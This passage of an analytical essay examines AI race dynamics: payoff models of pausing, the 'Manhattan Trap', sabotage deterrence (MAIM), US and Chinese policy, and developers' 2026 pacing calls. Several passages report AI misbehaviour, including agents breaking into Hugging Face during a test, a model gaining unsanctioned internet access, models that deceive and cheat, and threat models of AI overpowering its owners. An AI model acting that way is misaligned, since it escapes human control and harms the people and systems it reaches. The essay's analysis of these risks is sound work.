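| Both pause | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| The rival races, it pauses | 0.69 | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.66 | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When W is only 0.1, a country does better by pausing no matter what its rival does. It would gain little by winning, and a catastrophe would destroy the large benefits it could have had in second place. This holds even if C is 0, meaning a catastrophe wipes out the benefits but does no further harm.

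When W is 1, whether the two countries slow down depends on C. When C is also 1, both race, although both would be better off if both paused. Once C exceeds about 1.6, each prefers to pause if the other does, so each only needs to trust that the other will pause. A country will pause even while its rival races only if C exceeds about 8.9, because it then cares more about the danger it would add by racing than about losing.

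A less predictable contest lowers both thresholds, because a racing country can't be sure its extra speed will bring victory. If Roussel and colleagues' measure of uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A greater chance of catastrophe can make an agreement to pause more attractive and pausing alone less attractive. In this model, countries gain speed by giving up safety, so a racer that accepts a 30 per cent risk instead of 15 per cent also moves faster. Its chance of beating a rival that pauses rises from 82 to 95 per cent. The threshold for a joint pause falls to about 0.6, but the threshold for pausing alone rises to about 21.

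If one country is ahead, the two may also disagree about pausing. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, with the risk back at 15 per cent and W at 1. If C is 2, the leader prefers to pause even while its rival races, since it would still win about 62 per cent of the time. The follower prefers to race because it is unlikely to win otherwise. Only the follower would then need persuading to join a moratorium.

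Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited today but improving, because people increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious danger. They cite opinion polls, statements by scientists and the international safety summits that began in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government considers the danger large enough to outweigh the benefits of winning the race, since a government gives up far less by signing a declaration than by falling behind.

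### Why the "suicide region" gives the opposite answer

In the models above, rivals slow down once the danger is great enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes instead that even an enormous shared danger has no effect on when they deploy AGI. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what happens if a rival waits.

The first player to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the players share its value V, of which the follower gets a fraction S. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π).

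Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI has an even chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player 100, and the follower gets nothing. Each player prefers leading to following once V exceeds 20, but leading is profitable only when V exceeds 120. The suicide region lies between these values. If V is 60, the leader can expect −30 and the follower −50, so each would rather lead. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 instead of 100, players still prefer to lead once V exceeds 20, but leading is profitable only when V exceeds 1,020.

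This result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy regardless, as does the argument for joining a dangerous race because it will go on anyway. If neither player deployed, both would get 0. The paper's justification for the assumption is that it models a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. In the pacing model, by contrast, firms can respond to each other, and joint restraint removes the danger.

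The suicide region also requires first place to be worth far more than second. In the example, it disappears if the follower gets about 45 per cent of the AGI's value. The paper also assumes that an AGI is equally dangerous whoever deploys it. It includes a formula in which safety improves with research time, but a player compares leading and following at the same moment, so it can't count on a later, safer deployment.

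Dropping the assumption that every player's AGI is equally dangerous can make the race worse. Many developers believe they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 per cent chance. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, deploying before its rival reduces the player's expected loss by 10, which is enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. The player would then deploy even an AGI with no economic value to keep its rival from going first.

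These models therefore make different predictions about a serious accident short of catastrophe. If the accident convinced everyone that the hazard was higher, firms in the pacing model could move from racing to pacing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that the accident would change little by itself. It could even speed up players who think they are the safest, because a worse catastrophe gives them a stronger reason to get ahead of rivals.

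### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from the case for an American project to build superintelligence before China does. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect racing to be disastrous.

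If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, rival nuclear powers would have good reason to attack a project to build it before the project succeeded. The leading country could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing either. It could try to keep the project secret, but it would need huge data centres that satellites can see. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win. The race would then be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

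The leader also has to control what it builds. An AI strong enough to overwhelm the world's armies could also overwhelm its owner. Katzke and Futerman add that if AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in capability. Such a jump would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

Even an AI that remained under control could endanger the country that built it, because the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American project meant to protect democracy from authoritarian rivals might end democracy in the United States.

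Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", a coordination game in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that cooperates alone gets 0, although the paper's table swaps these last two payoffs. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. If mutual cooperation were worth only 3, that chance would have to be at least one in two. The worse a race is compared with mutual cooperation, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will cooperate.

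### Who could reasonably race anyway?

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state would build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control and ending humanity, but that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. If it also considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, because either would end the United States as an independent power, then building looks safer.

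This reasoning is consistent, but it depends heavily on how bad a rival's victory would be. If the United States considered a Chinese victory less than half as bad as extinction, it would do better to hold back. It should also hold back if an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent. The 20 per cent also depends on what the United States does, since an American project would give China a stronger reason to start its own.

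An agreement is much harder to reach with a government that thinks the danger is small. If it put the risk from its own project at 1 per cent and still saw a rival's victory as being as bad as extinction, it would hold back only if the chance of a rival project was below 1 per cent. Hardly any inspection system could provide that much confidence. *The Manhattan Trap* deliberately takes no position on how likely a loss of control is. A very rapid jump in capability would make control harder, but a government that trusts its engineers could accept the rest of the argument and still race.

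Governments could also race for better weapons or faster growth without considering that they might lose control of the AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. This would make them less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to take precautions.

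Rivals might also slow down if they doubted that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Rendall and colleagues discuss the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, a rival's victory would be easier to survive, so the military reason to race would be weaker. But they warn that a government that wrongly feared for its deterrent might still act rashly in a crisis.

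A state could also want automated research mainly for economic growth. It might expect a large and lasting lead, yet see little risk that its rivals would go to war or that its AI could overpower an army. *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't rule out this kind of competition, since its argument covers only a race to superintelligence and allows states to pursue a general technological lead. But automated AI research could draw a state that wanted only growth into a race to superintelligence, and its government might not know when the project had become one its rivals would fight to stop.

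## Do states have reasons of their own to race?

A company that comes second can still grow, and it can sue a rival that breaks a contract or wrecks its property. No court can protect a state in the same way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states with no authority above them have to rely on their own strength, so each tries not to become weaker than its rivals.

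A country can grow richer and still lose relative strength. Suppose two countries each produce 100 a year and spend a tenth of it on defence. Automated labour then doubles the first country's output and quadruples the second's, so their defence budgets go from 10 each to 20 and 40. A company whose sales had doubled would probably be content, but the first country's government could reasonably feel less safe. This worry applies only between countries that might fight, so Belgium doesn't rearm when the French economy grows.

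### Promises a stronger rival could break

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, since war destroys things that both sides could have shared. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state whose power is growing may promise not to exploit it, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power make this problem especially dangerous.

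Suppose two countries divide something worth 10 a year for ten years. A war would cost each of them 5 and give the winner everything that remained. If each has an even chance of winning today, fighting is worth 45 to each: half of the total of 100, minus the cost of 5. An equal split is worth 50 to each, so both prefer peace.

Now suppose one country will automate its weapons research within a year and would then win a war 90 per cent of the time. If the other country fought next year, it could expect only a tenth of the remaining 90, minus 5, which is 4. Its rival would have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the rival handed over all 10 this year, the weaker country would get only 14 by waiting, so it would do better to fight now.

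If the same shift took nine years, the weaker country's chance of winning would fall by only four or five percentage points a year. Waiting a year would then be worth up to 46, slightly more than fighting, and the rising country could keep the peace with concessions. So a sudden advance in automated research is more dangerous than a gradual one, even if both end with the same balance of power.

A state that fears such a jump can speed up its own research to prevent the shift instead of going to war. This gives two states a reason to race even if neither has hostile plans today, because each has to consider what the other might do with a large lead ten years from now. A treaty to share the gains has the same problem, since the winner could later stop sharing.

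Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built their bombs. The commitment problem can make an attack tempting without making it inevitable. An American lead in AI could similarly tempt China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the companies' work before the advantage became permanent.

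### From automated research to weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 automated researchers doing a decade of AI development in a year. A state could then use the resulting AI for weapons.

Some of those weapons, such as better drones or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's power grid, would let a state defeat its rivals in most conflicts but would leave the rivals' nuclear weapons intact. To dominate a nuclear power completely, a state would also need to find that power's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down nearly all of its missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues offer these as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are.

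Cyber operations are probably the fastest way to turn research into power. A new missile needs prototypes, test flights, a factory and trained crews, whereas an army can copy a new hacking tool at once. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations, Kat Duffy describes a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. AI agents carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation on their own.

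A lead in hacking may not last, because victims can repair the flaws they discover. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of power and water systems often leave known flaws open for years, since they can't easily switch the systems off. An attacker who knows of many flaws that its victims haven't discovered might also save them for the first day of a war, when the damage would matter most.

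### Preparing many plans at once

Chris McGuire, writing in the same collection, expects AI to do more of the work in logistics, intelligence analysis and weapons design. Military planning combines much of this work. A staff has to decide which forces go where, how fuel and ammunition will reach them, and what to do if the enemy responds unexpectedly.

The number of situations an operation could face doubles with each yes-or-no question that is still open. Ten such questions, such as whether a port stays open or an ally allows overflights, produce 1,024 combinations. A human staff prepares for a handful of them. Copies of an AI planner could write a plan for every one, have other copies play the enemy, and revise all the plans each morning.

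Armed forces have begun to test AI planning tools. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI, then run by Alexandr Wang, to build a planning system called Thunderforge. It was meant to draft plans and test them in simulated wars, initially for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The same month, NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield information and helps commanders plan operations. In American air force trials that year, AI tools produced possible plans of attack in seconds while human teams needed minutes, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked.

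Contracts and trials don't show that AI has changed how armies fight. Michael Horowitz, another contributor to the collection by McGuire and colleagues, judged around the start of 2026 that the Pentagon was still mostly experimenting, even with proven forms of AI. Adam Segal writes in the same collection that China's army also wants AI to speed up its communication and decisions, but that its progress in adopting AI is hard to measure from outside.

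If both sides planned faster, their leaders could have less time to think. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warns that AI command systems shorten the time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. A country that feared its rival's planning speed might also hand more decisions to its own machines.

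### What planning can't supply

Amdahl's law implies that an army gains little from instant planning if other steps take most of the time. If planning an operation takes three days and moving the troops, fuel and ammunition takes another 27, instant planning shortens the preparation by only a tenth. But if air defences have ten minutes to respond to an attack and spend nine of them deciding what to do, instant planning frees those nine minutes. Automated planning should therefore help most when the forces are already in place and events move fast.

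Automated planning helps much less in a long war. An army with three weeks' worth of missiles has none left in the fourth week, however good its plan. Western factories struggled for years to make artillery shells as fast as Ukraine fired them. Bauschard makes a similar point about drones, which need minerals, components, energy, factories and engineers, and then military units that know how to use them. Automated engineers could eventually help build more factories, but a country that goes to war next month has to fight with the stockpiles and factories it already has.

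Soldiers also have to practise, and no army can rehearse 1,024 plans, so many would require units to do things they had never done together. And to choose the right plan, a commander must know which of the 1,024 situations has come about. If reports on each of the ten uncertain facts are right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 35 per cent of the time. The enemy will try to make the reports less accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could produce elaborate deceptions. If so, better research might make planning harder for everyone.

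The country with the best automated planners might therefore lose to one with more factories, unless it won quickly. Bauschard argues that claims about who leads in AI mean little until someone specifies the military capability, the size of the lead and how long it would last.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of a rival's future power could prevent a race to superintelligence instead of causing one. They agree with *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals would have good reason to wreck a superintelligence project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would have less reason to start one.

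They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin by spying on the developers. It could then use hackers or insiders to secretly sabotage the training so that the finished model performed poorly, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, it could fire missiles at the site or threaten other targets.

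The project's owner would struggle to defend it. No country can reliably protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

The threat of sabotage has to be credible enough to outweigh the prize. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to its owner, a sabotaged one leaves the owner 50 worse off, and not trying is worth 0. The owner holds back only if the chance of sabotage exceeds 100/150, or two thirds. If success is worth 1,000, the chance has to exceed about 95 per cent. A bigger prize also gives rivals a stronger reason to attack, so the outcome depends on whether they can find the project and stop it in time.

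### Detection, escalation and dispersed computers

Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing, and chips that serve customers one day could run automated researchers the next. A rival that waited for proof might act too late, but if it attacked on suspicion, it might start a conflict by hitting a data centre that was only running a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether the project kept to agreed limits.

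Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so covert sabotage is easy to hide, but a state that blames a software bug for its failed run learns nothing about its rival's determination. Deterrence requires each side to know that the other can and will attack, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to different provocations. They compare this with the care nuclear powers took to manage their standoff, including a 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable.

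Better security could make deterrence more dangerous. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), AI-assisted surveillance may eventually make secret sabotage impossible, and developers may learn to resist cyberattacks. A state would then have only the threat of missiles left, and would have to risk war each time it wanted to stop a rival's training run. The paper still argues that deterrence has an advantage over racing, because mutual threats slow both sides down.

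An essay for the Lowy Institute rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence, arguing that each side would launch an unsafe system to keep the other from launching first, as in the suicide-region model. This objection is strongest if a project can go from harmless to decisive within days. If that takes a year, rivals have time to intervene, and the developer knows they do.

MAIM also depends on computing being concentrated at a few sites. A saboteur who can knock out any given site 95 per cent of the time would stop a project that can continue at any one of twenty sites only about 36 per cent of the time, well below the two thirds needed in the earlier example. A project reduced to one site would work more slowly, with only part of the compute. But an attack on a data centre doesn't destroy a finished model if its owner keeps a copy elsewhere, so sabotage is better at delaying new models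 than at taking away existing ones.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy for the United States whose main uncertainties include whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. RAND recommends spending money now to keep several options available. In the option it calls deterrence, the United States would halt its own most advanced development and threaten other countries' projects. Clark thinks the country is currently doing something closer to pure acceleration.

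### American talk of a lead

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. An advisory proposal isn't government policy, and the word "superintelligence" is now weak evidence of American aims. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), so an official may now use the term for something as ordinary as a customer-service program.

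Statements about pace are better evidence. In an essay that Bauschard quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because a Chinese lead could bring military domination. If his advice reflects how companies and officials decide, the United States is racing, since it would go more slowly without a rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants American laboratories to stay ahead. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he calls their lead the best defence against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. But a government can want a lead over China without wanting to build superintelligence.

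### China's emphasis on adoption

China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for researchers to explore paths to AGI. Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan treats AGI separately from ordinary large models, so the term no longer just means AI with many uses. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and the government's 2026 AI programme focuses on applying the technology. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced.

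Prominent Chinese figures defend the same priorities. Qian cites Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy and thinks delivering AI to everyone matters more than the grand story of AGI. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei takes a similar view. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses a July 2026 speech by President Xi Jinping. One participant thinks the speech makes most sense if Xi sees AI as a normal technology. Another suggests that the government could change its mind after seeing a more frightening model, as the White House did.

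Articles on *Qiushi*'s website in November were mainly about productivity. According to 求是网's *让人工智能技术潜力更好转化为生产率增长* (2026), the economic value of AI will depend less and less on how fast its abilities improve and more on how well businesses use them. Small companies can rent a good model cheaply but may not be able to reorganise their production around it. 求是网's *人工智能技术潜力不会自动转化为生产率增长* (2026) adds that the computer and the internet also took years to raise productivity, because firms first had to change how they worked.

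### Ding's case for diffusion

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses historical cases to argue that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and machine tools, through their whole economies than by inventing them or dominating the newest industry. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because it trained many ordinary engineers and used machines more widely. A century later, Japan led parts of the electronics industry, but the United States made better use of computers across its economy.

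If AI follows the same pattern, a state gains little by automating research a few months before its rival. It should put more effort into training engineers, updating factories and helping small firms, none of which requires rushing frontier research. Ding has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so his theory doesn't imply that China is winning. His argument fits the worry on *Qiushi*'s website about small companies.

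The theory's main weakness here is that its examples took decades and depended on human workers. Suppose one country gets a technology two years before another but needs twenty years to spread it, while the second needs ten. The second country finishes eight years earlier. If automated workers made the spread ten times faster in both countries, the first would finish after two years and the second after three, so the two-year lead would decide the outcome. Ding's argument is also about economic power, but a state might use a new cyberweapon long before AI had reached its factories.

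### Chinese work on self-improving AI

Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from robots that learn by acting in the physical world. Qian suspects that their circumstances encourage this view. Chinese companies are short of chips but have excellent factories, so they have a reason to prefer a theory in which factories matter more. American companies have plenty of chips and expect AI that writes software to lead to AGI.

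Despite these differences, laboratories in both countries are automating research. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had found more than a hundred new designs for neural networks in two days. The developer MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 per cent of its new code. Neither described this work as recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI that repeatedly improves itself. Qian warns that foreign analysts who look for the phrase will miss such work.

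By September, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was openly using the phrase "recursive self-improvement". It had just raised 33.5 billion yuan and set aside 60 per cent for this work, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). The company wants its models to produce their own training data, build their own practice tasks and improve the systems they run on.

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, offered a first example. 吕 (2026), in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*, reports that agents did most of the work of moving one of the company's models onto Chinese-made chips, and that within two weeks the system was processing 3.2 times as much text. Tang said a minimal self-improvement loop was running but full self-improvement was still far away. People still set the goals and reviewed every risky change. The agents had often got stuck because they couldn't tell why a change made things worse, so engineers built quick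 tests to locate the fault.

This is engineering, which AI already does well. The software for the new chips was also immature, which probably left easy improvements to find. The example is little evidence of whether Zhipu's AI could choose a promising research direction. But it shows that a Chinese developer is working on the same feedback loop as its American rivals, using Chinese chips.

Zhipu isn't alone in its interest in AI that improves itself. Chinese researchers from leading universities and technology companies have set out five stages towards it, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in an AI far beyond human ability. They may therefore want automated research without expecting it to bring world domination.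 That can't reassure American planners much, because the commitment problem means they have to worry about what China could do with the technology later, whatever its developers want now.

### The *Qiushi* warning and the Trump–Xi talks

Chinese views of the danger are also changing. In September 2026, *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, in The Straits Times, described Beijing as dismissing American "fearmongering" about AI destroying humanity and worrying more about people using AI to tear society apart. Two months later, 青原 wrote in *Qiushi* that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

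The China analyst Matt Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Other readers may see it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The article calls for international governance and blames unnamed countries for destroying trust with export controls and exclusive alliances, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

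Three days after the article appeared, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans to always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not be able to launch major military operations by itself. China's short published record of the meeting adds little detail.

Such an agreement could reduce the risk that automated commanders start or widen a war. It may also be fairly easy to accept while armies don't yet trust AI to fight on its own, and harder to keep if an army loses a battle because of a human decision. Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect it. In the same interview, Reuters reports, he said that China still could not buy any American chip more advanced than Nvidia's second-tier H200. Nothing he described limits how fast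 either country may develop AI.

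## How are the leading developers behaving, and could restraint be checked?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government limits how fast AI may advance, so a handful of companies mostly set the pace. Nobody can observe how fast a company would have moved without rivals, but some behavior is more likely in a race than in ordinary investment. A racing company might spend far more than its revenue, keep its best models for its own research, weaken its promises to pause, or justify its speed by citing its rivals' progress.

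### Spending and unreleased models

Anthropic's securities filing shows $895 billion of spending commitments, about thirteen years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Only about $70 billion of that falls due within a year, and the company would take in about $110 billion over the same period if revenue grew by 20 per cent a quarter. The size of the commitments seems to fit the first description, but a company with no rivals would also sign contracts early if it expected many more customers, because data centres take years to build.

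Heavy spending can also make it hard to slow down later. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), an essay by a supporter of the July statement on pacing, raises the concern that the two leading companies have to both compete in the market and repay their debts. A company with large bills to pay might keep moving fast even if every competitor offered to stop.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic told investors in a leaked prospectus about a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what executives believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals people intend, had no such legal reason to exaggerate when he put the chance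 that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. People who believe this and keep building may think the race would go on without them, or that their own work makes it safer.

The evidence on unreleased models is harder to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Five days later, Axios reports, it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. But every developer has a next model in preparation, and a careful one would hold it back for safety tests. Government reviews may also delay release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives federal officials priority access to new systems.

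An outsider would need to know how a company is using a model it has withheld. A model awaiting tests needs few chips, while thousands of copies doing research need many. OpenAI also announced that week that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", so at least some of its AI was doing research. A company without rivals might also have used its AI for research.

### Promises to pause

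Anthropic's record on pausing is stronger evidence of a race. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. It kept warning about the danger, which suggests that it had not stopped believing in it. By June it was asking for a way to slow down together. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced development. Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake.

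Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on without the democracies. Money was another obstacle. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also cited foreign competition, saying "We can't pause" because China wouldn't.

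### The September call for pacing

On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

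He proposes that every leading developer admit outside evaluators and give them the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Their governments would help them do this and would also seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not others followed.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that matter. He compares studying those failures then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. AI could do much of this safety research, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that the work would still take time.

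Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that AI development needs to slow down. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further, saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

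These statements are evidence that the leaders don't want to go as fast as they can, but there could still be a race. An executive who would slow down if rivals did too is going faster than he would without them. If the leaders mean what they say, their situation resembles a coordination game more than a prisoner's dilemma, and each mainly needs confidence that the others would slow down too.

Developers' calls for restraint may also mean less than they seem to. Amodei writes that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He does want a law with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people. He also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, even if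 its lead helps it spread good safety practices.

### Did OpenAI's pauses slow development?

OpenAI has stopped some of its work. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. That month it also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

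OpenAI accepted these delays while its rivals kept working, so the fear of falling behind did not outweigh every danger. But the delays were short. The two dated pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7 per cent of a year, and the August one covered only part of the company's training. A developer whose research had doubled in speed could stop completely for 25 days and, within 25 days of restarting, catch up to where its old pace would have taken it.

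OpenAI also kept releasing products. Astra came out about four weeks after the company said it would slow down. During the September pause, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and held its annual developer event, where it introduced a new personal assistant.

The pauses therefore look more like temporary stops to fix a problem than a decision to develop AI more slowly. To show a lasting slowdown, OpenAI would have to publish evidence such as a falling share of compute going to capability research, or longer gaps between equally large improvements. METR's measurements show progress speeding up at Anthropic, which also called for pacing. Both companies might have moved even faster without their safety concerns, but there isn't enough public information to tell how much faster.

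OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This may free its managers from some pressure to grow, but Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

### Whom would a slowdown serve?

Critics suspected a business motive. Berkowitz quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei was arguing for an end to open source and for concentrating power in Anthropic. The July statement had met similar objections, although its signers came from several competing companies. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signers. The AI Daily Brief sees merit in the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could stop on its own.

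A rule can help or hurt the leaders, depending on what it requires. Suppose audits and evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year. Anthropic would pay less than a thousandth of its revenue, but a start-up with a budget of $100 million would have to spend half of it. A speed limit on developing the most advanced models would instead hurt the leaders by letting followers catch up. Anthropic wants the government to keep the most advanced chips from China, which would protect every American developer from Chinese competition.

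Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would create time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead, which makes the proposal easier for the leaders to accept and less attractive to anyone behind them. There is also reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's position on audits. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Altman has promised to let evaluators in voluntarily, but a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation if it dislikes the findings.

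A proposal can be right even if the motive behind it is selfish. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down purely to protect their profits, and everyone is safer as a result. But a selfish motive is a reason to judge each measure by whom it restrains.

### What the White House Accord covers

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". President Trump described it as "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Amodei called it "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

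The Accord had no deadlines until December. The table shows the dates the companies then accepted, as listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), and what each promise leaves open.

| Deadline | What each company promises | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a project |
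| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
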